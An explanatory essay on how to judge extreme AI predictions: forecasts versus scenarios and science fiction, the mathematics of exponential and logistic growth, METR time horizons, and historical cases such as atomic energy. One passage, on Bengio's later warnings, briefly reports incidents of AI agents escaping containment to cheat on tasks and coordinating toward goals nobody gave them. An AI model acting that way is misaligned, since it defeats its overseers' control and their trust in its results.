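# Exponential progress in AI and the line between science fiction and scientific speculation

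## What do forecast, speculation and exponential growth mean?

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Bacteria in a fresh dish grow this way for some hours, and savings do for as long as the bank pays compound interest. At least one measure of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do has grown roughly this way since 2019. A quantity that doubles every six months is about a thousand times larger after five years. A prediction of that increase will sound far-fetched at the start, like science fiction, but it will be right if the growth continues and badly wrong if it stops.

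People debating the future of AI often predict systems that will do months of skilled work unaided or design their own successors. Supporters tend to call these predictions forecasts, and critics tend to call them science fiction. Both terms have fairly definite meanings, and so do two others that people often confuse with them.

### Four kinds of statement about the future

A **forecast** gives an event, a date and a probability, and describes the event precisely enough that people who disagree beforehand can agree afterwards on whether it happened. An example, with a made-up probability, is "There is a 40% chance that before 1 January 2029 an AI system will complete, without human help, at least half of a published set of software projects that each take a skilled programmer a month." One outcome cannot show that 40% was the right probability, because the forecast allows for both outcomes.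 Checking the probability requires many forecasts. About four in ten of the events to which a forecaster gives a 40% chance should happen. Forecasters call this match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration.

A **scenario** describes one detailed path among many. A scenario on the same subject might read: "In spring 2028 a software company hands a month-long project to an AI system and gets it back in two days. By summer the company has stopped hiring junior programmers and its rivals have followed. By winter the government, facing a jump in graduate unemployment, taxes the use of such systems." Nobody should expect all of this to happen. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Detail makes a scenario more useful for planning but less likely to come true as written.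 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote a well-known AI scenario, says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a future in detail produces specific hypotheses, which are valuable even when any particular one is improbable.

A **scientific speculation** is a claim argued from known mechanisms that nobody can yet test. An example is the claim that a machine could one day do every kind of intellectual work that people do, because the brain is a physical system that already does this work and no known law limits the ability to living tissue. This claim has no date or probability to check against events, but a critic can still dispute the argument, for instance by denying that the brain's physical workings are all that matters.

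**Science fiction** tells a story, and its author may think the events likely or impossible without saying which. An author might write, "On the last night of the project the machine asked whether it might keep a copy of the code, and Marta, who had worked beside it for a month, found that she could not refuse." A reader who objects that this has only a 2% chance of happening has misunderstood what kind of text it is.

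Climate researchers needed similar definitions because their work depends on guesses about economies and emissions decades ahead. IPCC (2007), part of the fourth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, classifies descriptions of the future by how much of the world they cover, how plausible they are, and whether they state a likelihood. It defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description with no stated likelihood, and a "projection" as a model's estimate of a single element, such as emissions. The closest entry to science fiction, which is not itself listed, is the "artificial experiment", which follows a coherent logic without regard to plausibility in order to study a process or convey an insight. The typology describes plausibility as subjective, so two careful readers can disagree about whether the same text is a scenario or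 an artificial experiment.

Something like this happened to the scenario that Lifland helped to write. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a story with specific dates about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds ever more capable AI systems. They call it a "scenario forecast", say it depicts one of many possible futures, and state that their goal is predictive accuracy. A column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), described it as in essence rigorously researched science fiction. Each label fits part of the work, which has the characters and incidents of a story, the single path of a scenario, and enough dates for readers to check it later.

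The title also causes confusion. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode) for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work). Their medians, the years by which they thought the chance reached one half, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the remainder over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, but the running total passes one half only in 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post that accompanied the scenario, one of the scenario's co-authors suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would move more slowly in about four out of five of the futures he had in mind.

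Governments that use scenarios usually publish several side by side, which makes it harder to mistake one for a forecast. The British Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* and warned that they were not predictions. It built them from critical uncertainties, such as how capable the most advanced systems will be and who will own them. They are meant for testing whether a policy would work across different outcomes, and can be useful for that even if none of them comes true.

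### Four kinds of growth

Many forecasts about technology begin with extrapolation, which means extending a measured trend beyond the data. The result depends heavily on which curve the forecaster extends. In the formulas below, x₀ is the starting value and t is the number of periods that have passed.

*Linear* growth adds the same amount in every period:

x(t) = x₀ + at

*Exponential* growth multiplies by the same factor b, greater than 1, in every period:

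x(t) = x₀ · bᵗ

An equivalent formula is x₀ · eᵏᵗ, where k, the growth rate, is the natural logarithm of b. The definition requires the increase in each period to be proportional to the size already reached. Exponential growth can therefore be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast. A town that grows by 1% a year grows exponentially and needs about 70 years to double.

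*Super-exponential* growth is faster still, because the factor itself rises. Many formulas have this property. In a simple one the factor is b in the first period, bc in the second, bc² in the third and so on, with c also greater than 1:

x(t) = x₀ · bᵗ · c^(t(t−1)/2)

Hyperbolic growth, x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/T), is an extreme form of super-exponential growth that reaches infinity at the finite time T. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before T. Super-exponential growth matters for AI mainly because of the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems and progress accelerates rapidly.

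*Logistic* growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling L:

x(t) = L / (1 + (L/x₀ − 1) · e⁻ᵏᵗ)

The reason for this shape is easier to see in the equation for the speed of growth, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write as

speed = k · (1 − x/L) · x

While x is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1, so the speed is approximately kx, the speed of exponential growth. As x rises, the bracket shrinks. The two effects balance at half the ceiling, where the speed reaches its maximum. After this inflection point growth slows, and near the ceiling it almost stops because the bracket is almost zero. An epidemic is the usual example. Every infected person can infect others, but as the disease spreads, fewer people are left to infect.

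All four quantities in the table start at 1. The linear quantity adds 1 per period, and the exponential one doubles. The super-exponential one begins by doubling, and its growth factor then rises by a tenth each period. The logistic one has the same initial growth rate as the exponential and a ceiling of 100.

| Period | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
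| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 28.3 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 83 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 267 | 39.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 947 | 56.4 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 3,692 | 72.1 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 15,827 | 83.8 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 74,640 | 91.2 |

After two periods, someone whose measurements could be off by a tenth could rule out the linear column but little else. By the tenth period, the columns range from 11 to nearly 75,000. The logistic quantity makes its largest gain between periods 6 and 7, just as it passes half its ceiling and begins to slow down.

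### Doubling time and the logarithmic scale

The doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. Under exponential growth it never changes, whatever size the quantity has reached, and it follows directly from the factor:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln b

At low growth rates, dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives the approximate doubling time, so something that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years.

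A doubling time summarizes a trend compactly, but small errors in it become large ones when somebody extrapolates. With a doubling time of six months, a quantity doubles ten times in five years and grows 1,024-fold. If the doubling time is really a third shorter, at four months, the quantity doubles fifteen times and grows 32,768-fold, which is 32 times as much.

Constant doubling also means that most of the growth comes near the end. In an old riddle, a water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond on day 30. It covers half the pond on day 29 but only about a thousandth on day 20, when a person walking past would probably not notice that the pond was filling up.

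On an ordinary graph an exponential curve looks like a flat line followed by a wall, and the flat part is hard to read. Researchers therefore often plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances along the axis stand for equal factors: the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula shows what this does to the curve:

log x(t) = log x₀ + t · log b

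The right-hand side is a starting value plus a fixed amount per period, which is the formula for linear growth, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Super-exponential growth bends upwards. Logistic growth follows the line at first, then bends towards the horizontal. Linear growth also flattens, because going from 1 to 2 is a doubling but going from 10 to 11 is a gain of only a tenth.

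### Two measures of AI, and a problem

Much of the argument about AI trends concerns two measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, and the success rate is 50% unless another is given. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, is a single score for a model's general capability that combines its results on 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

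The shape of a trend depends on the unit of measurement. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. Both can be true, just as loudness in decibels rises linearly when the power of a sound rises exponentially, because every ten decibels represent a tenfold increase in power. Epoch AI calls an ECI score by itself an abstract number, and a linear rise in it doesn't show how fast anything outside the index is growing. A claim that AI progress is exponential is therefore incomplete unless it names the quantity that is growing.

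Even a clearly named quantity is hard to extrapolate, because exponential growth and growth that will level off can look the same early on. For example, two logistic curves could have the same starting value and growth rate as the exponential column of the table, but ceilings of 1,000 and 100. After three periods, the exponential is at 8 and the logistic curves are at 7.9 and 7.5, a difference that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. After twenty periods, the exponential is above a million, while the logistic curves are at just under 1,000 and 100. Sandberg and colleagues make the general point that early data contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the inflection point. METR gives a similar reason in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for not fitting a logistic curve to its own measurements.

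Better measurements of early growth do not always show where it will stop. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-shaped curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even unlimited perfect observations from the early stretch would fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well. A forecaster could therefore know the doubling time precisely and still be unable to tell a sound extreme prediction from an absurd one, because that depends on where the growth stops. Estimating that point requires knowing what drives the growth and what could limit it.

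## Is it an objection that a prediction sounds like science fiction?

When early data cannot show where growth will stop, many people judge an extreme prediction by what it resembles, and predictions about advanced AI resemble science fiction films. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that public discussion often treats AGI as a science-fiction dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big technology companies pursue it as a serious goal. Fisher and Severini (2025) quote her in *Making AI Inevitable* and argue that believers and sceptics disagree less about AI itself than about how technological change works. In that dispute, people who say a prediction "sounds like science fiction" may be making any of several arguments, some much better than others.

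### The case for dismissal

Someone whose picture of AI comes from fiction has learned from a biased sample of possible futures, because writers pick stories for excitement. A film about a robot uprising needs heroes and a fight they might win, but a real disaster might not have either.

A more damaging suspicion is that the predictions themselves come from novels. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) describes how science fiction and engineering take ideas from each other. Novels have inspired several generations of engineers, and some universities use them to teach AI. In his view, this can make an idea familiar enough to crowd out alternatives, whether or not it is sound. Fisher and Severini credit Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, with the first published claim, in 1983, that a "technological singularity" was inevitable. The term means a point at which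 accelerating technology changes human life beyond recognition. Vinge thought nobody could yet predict the process leading to it, and he called that process "not important". If many engineers expect such a future because they grew up on the same books, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the novelists' opinion.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made the best-known version of the objection in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website Idle Words. He argues against the fear of superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. He says you can judge a strange claim from the inside view, by examining the arguments, or from the outside view, by ignoring them and looking at who is making them and in what setting. If people in robes come to your door with an unanswerable case that a UFO is about to land, he argues, you should still conclude that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski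 sees the same signs in the AI debate: a godlike being, a promise of immortality, urgency and a need for money. He calls the worry "string theory for computer programmers", because nobody could test it with the technology of the time. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still recommending the talk ten years later.

Grba observes that leading AI companies often warn about the dangers of AGI and then argue that only established firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to build it. A frightening prediction can therefore help a company make money by advertising its product and keeping out competitors.

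In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus makes most of these complaints. He calls the scenario a work of fiction, written like a thriller but "crafted to look like science", with interactive graphs and many citations. He thinks it helps companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money, although it was meant to slow them down. His main technical complaint is that the story never explains how each AI system leads to the next. One system uses "neuralese recurrence", which lets a model pass itself richer signals than written text, but Marcus sees no reason to think engineers could make this work on schedule. He does credit the scenario with a thoughtful appendix on when AI might surpass human programmers.

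Marcus also offers a calculation. Suppose that the story needs eight independent developments and that each has a 5% chance:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

Marcus concludes that the chance of the whole story is practically zero. That result depends almost entirely on the 5% chance he gives each step, a number he made up for the purpose. With 50% for each step the result is 0.4%, and with 80% it is 17%. The steps are also not independent, since an AI system that is excellent at research would make several of the later ones more likely. Many other stories could also end with very powerful AI, and Marcus himself says that a late step would only delay the rest of the timeline. His demand for a causal mechanism is a stronger point, because it would hold whatever the numbers were.

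### Fiction as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, agrees that stories make bad evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that people who hear about his subject immediately mention *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He argues that a novelist has to choose one sequence of events and fill in the details, and can't write that the hero had a 30% chance of carrying a sword and a 20% chance of carrying a crowbar.

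Yudkowsky's other argument is that a specific possibility needs a lot of evidence before it deserves discussion. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Picking a single future out of 2¹⁰⁰ candidates takes 100 bits, and after 98 bits only four candidates remain, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to reach the short list. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has put one candidate on the short list without any of that evidence.

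Believers make this mistake too, and Yudkowsky admits to it. When somebody cited a character in one of Vinge's novels to argue that brain implants would not add much intelligence, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional person.

Most of the essay is about people who treat films as a guide to what will happen, but the same reasoning applies to someone who says that machines will never overpower people *because* that is the plot of *The Terminator*. The companion website to Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the objection directly. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page on the site, describes science fiction authors as neither prophets nor "anti-prophets" whose words are sure to be wrong.

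Probability theory makes the point more exact:

odds after = odds before × P(appears in fiction | comes true) / P(appears in fiction | does not)

An idea's appearance in fiction is evidence for or against it only to the extent that writers cover true ideas more or less often than false ones. Writers described moon travel and nuclear bombs before they existed, but they have also described time machines. If, to use invented figures, novels anticipated 90% of the major technologies that arrived and describe 80% of the imaginable ones that never will, learning that an idea appears in novels would raise its probability from 10% to about 11%.

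Most detailed predictions about the distant future fail, whoever makes them, which is a good reason to start with low odds. A sceptic can point out that most inventions in science fiction never arrive, but lowering the odds again because a novelist once had the same idea would count the same failure rate twice.

Where a belief came from matters when the believer offers only confidence. If an investor is certain about superintelligence because of a favourite childhood story, that certainty gives the rest of us no reason to believe in it. But when someone sets out premises, other people can check them without knowing where they came from. In the better half of his talk, Cegłowski lists six premises behind the fear of superintelligence and disputes some of them. For instance, he denies that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing. The existence of stories about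 robots makes these objections neither stronger nor weaker.

Motives deserve similar treatment, partly because almost everyone in the debate has some. Fisher and Severini cite the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some of those who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would protect their own companies. Andreessen invests in AI and could lose money if governments restricted it. Marcus's essay ends with a request to subscribe to his newsletter. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the foundation's board, said in a lecture that there is a high risk of AI taking over within three years. His position could make him want the company to look powerful, or just as easily to look safe. A financial interest is a good reason to distrust an assurance that nobody outside can check,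 but a much weaker reason to distrust a measurement that a rival or an independent laboratory can repeat.

### Atomic energy, 1914 to 1945

In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel about a war fought with atomic bombs. Scientists already knew that radium gives off a lot of energy over a very long time, and Wells imagined that someone would learn to release such energy quickly. His bombs burned for days, unlike real ones. He had the general idea but no account of how anyone could do it.

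On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reasons. The year before, physicists in his own laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton carried, but almost all the protons missed, so the experiment used much more energy than it produced. A bigger machine would have had the same problem.

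Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed by it. He had read Wells's novel the year before. Within weeks he had thought of a way round Rutherford's difficulty, using neutrons, which have no electric charge and so enter a nucleus easily. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more atoms, and so on. In general, if each split causes k further splits, then after n generations the number is

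kⁿ

The reaction dies out if k, the average number of further splits each split causes, is below 1. If k is 2, the eightieth generation alone contains about 10²⁴ splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The experimenter supplies only the first neutron, so it no longer matters that most protons fired at nuclei miss.

Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He said afterwards that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. But he did not know which element would work, and he searched for years without success. In December 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he heard that chemists in Berlin had split uranium.

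Experts still disagreed about what would follow. Enrico Fermi, who later led the team that built the first reactor, put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%. He thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would work and take precautions. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, who set up a committee on uranium. The first reactor ran in December 1942, and the first bombs exploded in 1945.

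The idea stayed the same, but the grounds for believing in it changed. In 1914 a careful reader had little reason to think Wells's bomb more likely than his time machine. From 1933 there was a mechanism with one missing part, and from 1939 physicists could measure how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom gives off. Rutherford was right that the method he knew would fail, but he wrongly concluded that all other methods would fail too.

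People retell this story because the bomb worked, so it can't show how often such ideas succeed. Cegłowski's talk begins with an idea from the same project that turned out to be wrong. Before the first bomb test, physicists asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire by fusing nitrogen nuclei. Their calculations showed a satisfactory margin of safety. Setting the atmosphere on fire sounds at least as much like science fiction as a bomb that destroys a city. Physicists could tell which was possible because they understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate. Cegłowski tells the story to point out that nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

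### Yoshua Bengio changes his mind

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In early 2022 a Montreal newspaper published predictions that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and become a billion times smarter by mid-century. Bengio responded in *Superintelligence*, a post on his website, that the best researchers could not seriously make such predictions except as part of "a science fiction movie". He said that the dates had no scientific basis, and that the more precise they looked, the more suspicious readers should be. But he also wrote that people will be able to build machines smarter than themselves, though perhaps not wildly smarter.

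ChatGPT came out that November. Bengio told TIME that he had a "visceral" reaction to it, and he needed the winter and much of the spring to adjust. By August 2023 he had replaced his old estimate for human-level AI, "decades to centuries", with 5 to 20 years, at 90% confidence. That range, 2028 to 2043, just includes the year he had mocked. Bengio explains why he changed his estimate in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but its command of language surprised him. Then GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its designers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had mainly used more computing power and more or better data. He added that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction, and that ridiculing other people's views as science fiction is incompatible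 with an open mind.

His warnings have since become stronger. In September 2026 he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed safeguards like those for nuclear weapons, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). Two months later CBS News quoted him in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). His September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and worked together towards goals that nobody had given them. Cegłowski complained in 2016 that such worries were out of reach of experiment. These incidents don't involve superintelligence, but researchers can now study some of the behaviour in question directly.

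One expert's change of mind proves little about the future. It does seem to have gone against his own interests, since it meant doubting the value of his life's work, and he gives reasons that other people can examine. But his 2022 criticism that there was no scientific basis for predicting when superintelligence would arrive still has some force, and in 2023 he admitted that mathematical models of research and politics could not settle the debate. Giving a range of 5 to 20 years is more honest than naming a single year, but the range is still an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

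### Reasoning about machines that nobody can build yet

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, uses the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of machines that can't be built yet but whose physics is well understood. Ordinary engineers have to design something that a factory can make now, at a price someone will pay. Exploratory engineers drop both conditions and ask only what known physical law permits. They rely on well-understood physics, simple designs and large safety margins, so that moderate errors in the calculation don't change the conclusion. The method can show that a machine at least as good as the design is possible, but not when it could be built or whether anyone will want to build it.

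Rocketry is a good illustration. In 1903, more than half a century before the first satellite, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of space travel by rocket, based on the equation

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

To reach orbit, a rocket must gain about 9.4 km/s of speed, including what it loses on the way up. Burning hydrogen with oxygen, as Tsiolkovsky proposed, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s. The starting mass must then be about 8.5 times the final mass, so about 88% of the starting mass has to be hydrogen and oxygen. That is difficult but not absurd, and a critic in 1903 could have checked the calculation by hand.

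The method is less informative about AI. Human brains show that matter can be intelligent, and electronic signals travel faster than nerve signals. But no equation predicts scientific ability from computing power and training data, so nobody can calculate the safety margins.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to what people do with possibilities once they have them. In *If and Then* (2007), a critique of ethical writing about nanotechnology, he describes a common slide. A sentence opens with "if" and a remote possibility, and ends with "then" and a consequence that seems to demand action now. By the end the reader has forgotten the "if". Take the sentence "If AI systems could design their own successors, then people would lose control within months, so governments must decide today who will hold power afterwards." It starts as a supposition, and by the last clause the loss of control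 has become a fact to plan around. In numbers, let A be the condition and B the consequence. When B can only happen through A,

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If A has a 5% chance of happening and B is 90% likely once A happens, the chance of both is 4.5%, however well a writer argues that A would lead to B. Nordmann adds that ethical attention is scarce, and that giving it to incredible futures takes it away from existing problems.

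Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argues that if ethicists refused to discuss anything too speculative, new science would develop without moral guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would become impossible. She regards the amount of speculation as a distraction and thinks people should focus their attention where it best promotes what is valuable. Sometimes that means considering an unlikely event with very high stakes.

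These positions conflict less than they seem to. Roache is right that a 4.5% probability can be high enough to take seriously, as Fermi's 10% was in 1939. But her argument works only if somebody has estimated the probability, and Nordmann complains that writers lose track of it. Her approach is weakest where nobody can estimate it. Cegłowski and Grba point out that a large enough imagined benefit, multiplied by almost any invented probability, will justify almost anything.

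### Five tests

The cases above suggest five questions to put to a prediction that sounds like science fiction.

1. Does known physics allow it? A calculation can answer this, and so can an example in nature.
2. Is there a mechanism? Szilard had one in 1933, even though he lacked the right element. Vinge in 1983 thought that he didn't need one.
3. What has to happen first? A serious prediction implies earlier, smaller events that people can watch for.
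4. Is a relevant quantity already moving? It has to be close to the thing predicted. The historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal production, extended the pattern to human thought, and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He had measured coal.
5. What result would count against it? Without one, the prediction can survive any outcome.

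A claim that does well on all five can still be false, but people will be able to find out. Here is how three well-known predictions compare.

| Test | AI completes month-long software projects | AI automates AI research | Nanorobots work in human brains in the 2030s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Allowed: people do such projects | Allowed: people do such research | Probably allowed, though chemists dispute some designs |
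| Mechanism | More training, much of it on tasks that a computer can check | AI systems take over researchers' work and train their successors | Incomplete: no known way to make, power and steer the devices |
| Earlier steps | Projects of a day, then a week | Writing code, then running experiments, then choosing questions | Working devices in animals, then safety trials in people |
| Moving quantity | METR's time horizon | AI's share of the work, mostly as companies report it | None that measures such devices |
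| Contrary result | The time horizon stalls well short of a month | AI does most of the work and progress does not speed up | No trials in human brains by the mid-2030s |

The software prediction does best. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If the time horizon were ten hours, for example, it would need about four more doublings to reach that, which would take 16 months at a doubling time of four months and two years at six. Anyone can compare that with later measurements. But the measured quantity may not be close enough to the thing predicted. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, while real projects involve colleagues and customers who change their minds, and a 50% success rate would not satisfy most employers.

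The prediction about AI research has a more plausible mechanism than it had in 2016. Cegłowski objected then that no one can find the part of a brain that is good at surgery and improve it by operating on it, and that AI systems probably work the same way. This objection counts against a machine that rewrites its own mind over a weekend, but it has less force against a system that designs and trains the next model, as human researchers do now. Christiano describes the process this way, but he also says that machine learning is messier than mathematics, where he thinks AI has already produced a surge of discoveries, and that shortages of computing power slow it more. The prediction is that AI will do the research and that progress will then accelerate. Companies already report figures that bear on the first claim. The second depends on how much it helps to think faster when experiments still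 have to wait for computers, and it is easy to forget that this claim is conditional, which is the mistake Nordmann describes.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts, most recently in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), that in the 2030s tiny robots in our brains will connect us to computers in the cloud. Bacteria provide some support for the general idea, since they can sense their surroundings and move, and at about a thousandth of a millimetre long they are small enough to pass through the narrowest blood vessels. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's proposed method of having machines assemble such devices atom by atom could not work, and the two never settled their dispute. Researchers have put simple drug carriers made of folded DNA into mice, but these can't exchange signals with nerve cells.

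The date is much harder to defend. Kurzweil relies on his law of accelerating returns. As Fisher and Severini explain it, each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but another with a steeper curve takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. The best evidence for this comes from computer hardware. Faster computers may help people design nanorobots, but they don't shorten the years doctors must spend watching whether an implant harms its first patients. Kurzweil's prediction would be respectable exploratory engineering if he left out the decade, which he forecasts from measurements of computers rather than of medical progress.

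## Why does fast progress make extreme predictions harder to dismiss?

People often judge a prediction by how different it seems from the present. If an AI system can do two days of a programmer's work, one that can do three days of it seems close, while one that can do a year of it seems very far off. This method works well for things that change by steady amounts. It correctly rules out, for example, that a child who grows six centimetres a year will be three metres tall at twelve. But when a quantity doubles at regular intervals, the method makes large changes seem further off than they are.

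### Distance in doublings

The time a doubling quantity needs to reach a threshold depends on the number of doublings in between:

doublings = log₂(threshold / present level)

wait = doubling time × doublings

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this calculation starts from 16. A working month of 167 hours is about ten times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or 7 doublings away. The year is only about twice as many doublings away as the month, even though it is thirteen times as far away in hours.

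The table counts from the end of March 2026. METR has published both the slowest and the fastest of these doubling times, which are for different periods and differ by four months.

| Doubling time | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 89 days | January 2027 | December 2027 |

Suppose the horizon had just risen from 8 to 16 hours in four months. Someone who reads this as a gain of two hours a month will expect the horizon to reach a working month in 2032 and a working year in 2108. If they read it as a doubling every four months instead, they will expect those milestones in May 2027 and July 2028. Both forecasts use the same two measurements, so a person who assumes the steady monthly gain will find a prediction for 2028 absurd and feel that the data support this.

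Large mistakes about the threshold matter less than one might expect. Suppose METR's tasks overstate the systems' abilities so much that the true horizon on ordinary office work is 1.6 hours, a tenth of the measured 16. A factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings, so at four months per doubling the error would delay every predicted date by about 13 months.

An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion. If the true figure is seven months instead of four, a horizon of one working month comes 10 months later than expected, and a horizon of one working year comes 21 months later. A horizon of a hundred working years, 13.6 doublings away, comes 41 months later. The tenfold error therefore matters more for near thresholds, while an error in the doubling time matters more for distant ones. Critics who say that real work is messier than METR's tasks need to specify which error they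 mean. If messiness reduces the horizon by a constant factor, it delays every threshold by the same amount. If systems also improve more slowly at messy work, the doubling time is longer, which is a much better reason to doubt a distant prediction.

### "It has never happened"

No AI system has ever done a working year of programming unaided, and many people find that reason enough to doubt that one soon will. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If something has failed to happen on all of n occasions, the chance that it happens on the next one is

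1 / (n + 2)

Researchers have worked on AI for about seventy years. If each year counts as one occasion, the rule gives a chance of 1 in 72, or 1.4%, for the coming year. But the rule assumes that next year is the same kind of occasion as the previous seventy. In nearly all of those years, the longest task an AI system could manage was far shorter than a day.

As with ideas from fiction, the record counts as evidence only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. One hypothesis is that systems will do such work once their horizon reaches 2,000 hours, and another is that something will always prevent it. The horizon has never been near 2,000 hours, so a record without successes is almost certain under both hypotheses and hardly changes the odds between them. Similarly, someone who has watched a pan of water warm from 20 to 90 degrees has never seen it boil, but this is not evidence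 about what it will do at 100.

The record would be more informative if the quantity had already been high enough. If systems had spent three years with a measured horizon of 2,000 hours and still could not finish a year-long project, that would count heavily against the first hypothesis. Even now the record provides a little evidence, because success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. A system with a 16-hour horizon should occasionally finish a task of 40 or 50 hours. If it failed at all of several hundred such tasks, that would be some reason to suspect an obstacle that the trend does not show.

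Also, when a quantity keeps doubling, every new level is unprecedented. Even a correct prediction of its future level will describe something unprecedented, so the lack of precedent is a poor reason to dismiss a prediction.

All of this removes one reason to dismiss extreme predictions, but it doesn't show that they are likely. Suppose someone gave AI systems a 1% chance of doing most month-long software projects by 2029, only because a month seemed so much longer than 16 hours. That person now needs another basis for an estimate. The arithmetic of doublings can't determine how likely the trend is to last, or how likely the measured ability is to carry over to real projects if it does. Someone who puts those chances at 60% and 50% should multiply them and estimate 30%. Someone who puts them at 10% and 20% should estimate 2%, which is not much higher than before.

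The quantity that doubles may also be a poor guide to the thing predicted, as coal was for Henry Adams. Computing power for weather forecasts has grown exponentially for decades, but the range of useful forecasts has grown by only about one day per decade. Small errors in measurements of the atmosphere also grow exponentially as a forecast extends further ahead, so each extra day requires a large improvement. A detailed forecast for one afternoon a year from now remains out of reach.

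### The pond and the chessboard

Writers usually illustrate the power of doubling with a story, such as the one about the water lily that covers half its pond on day 29. Another is the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked a king for one grain on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Teichman and Zamir (2022) cite a medieval biographical dictionary for the legend and give the total for all 64 squares as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains.

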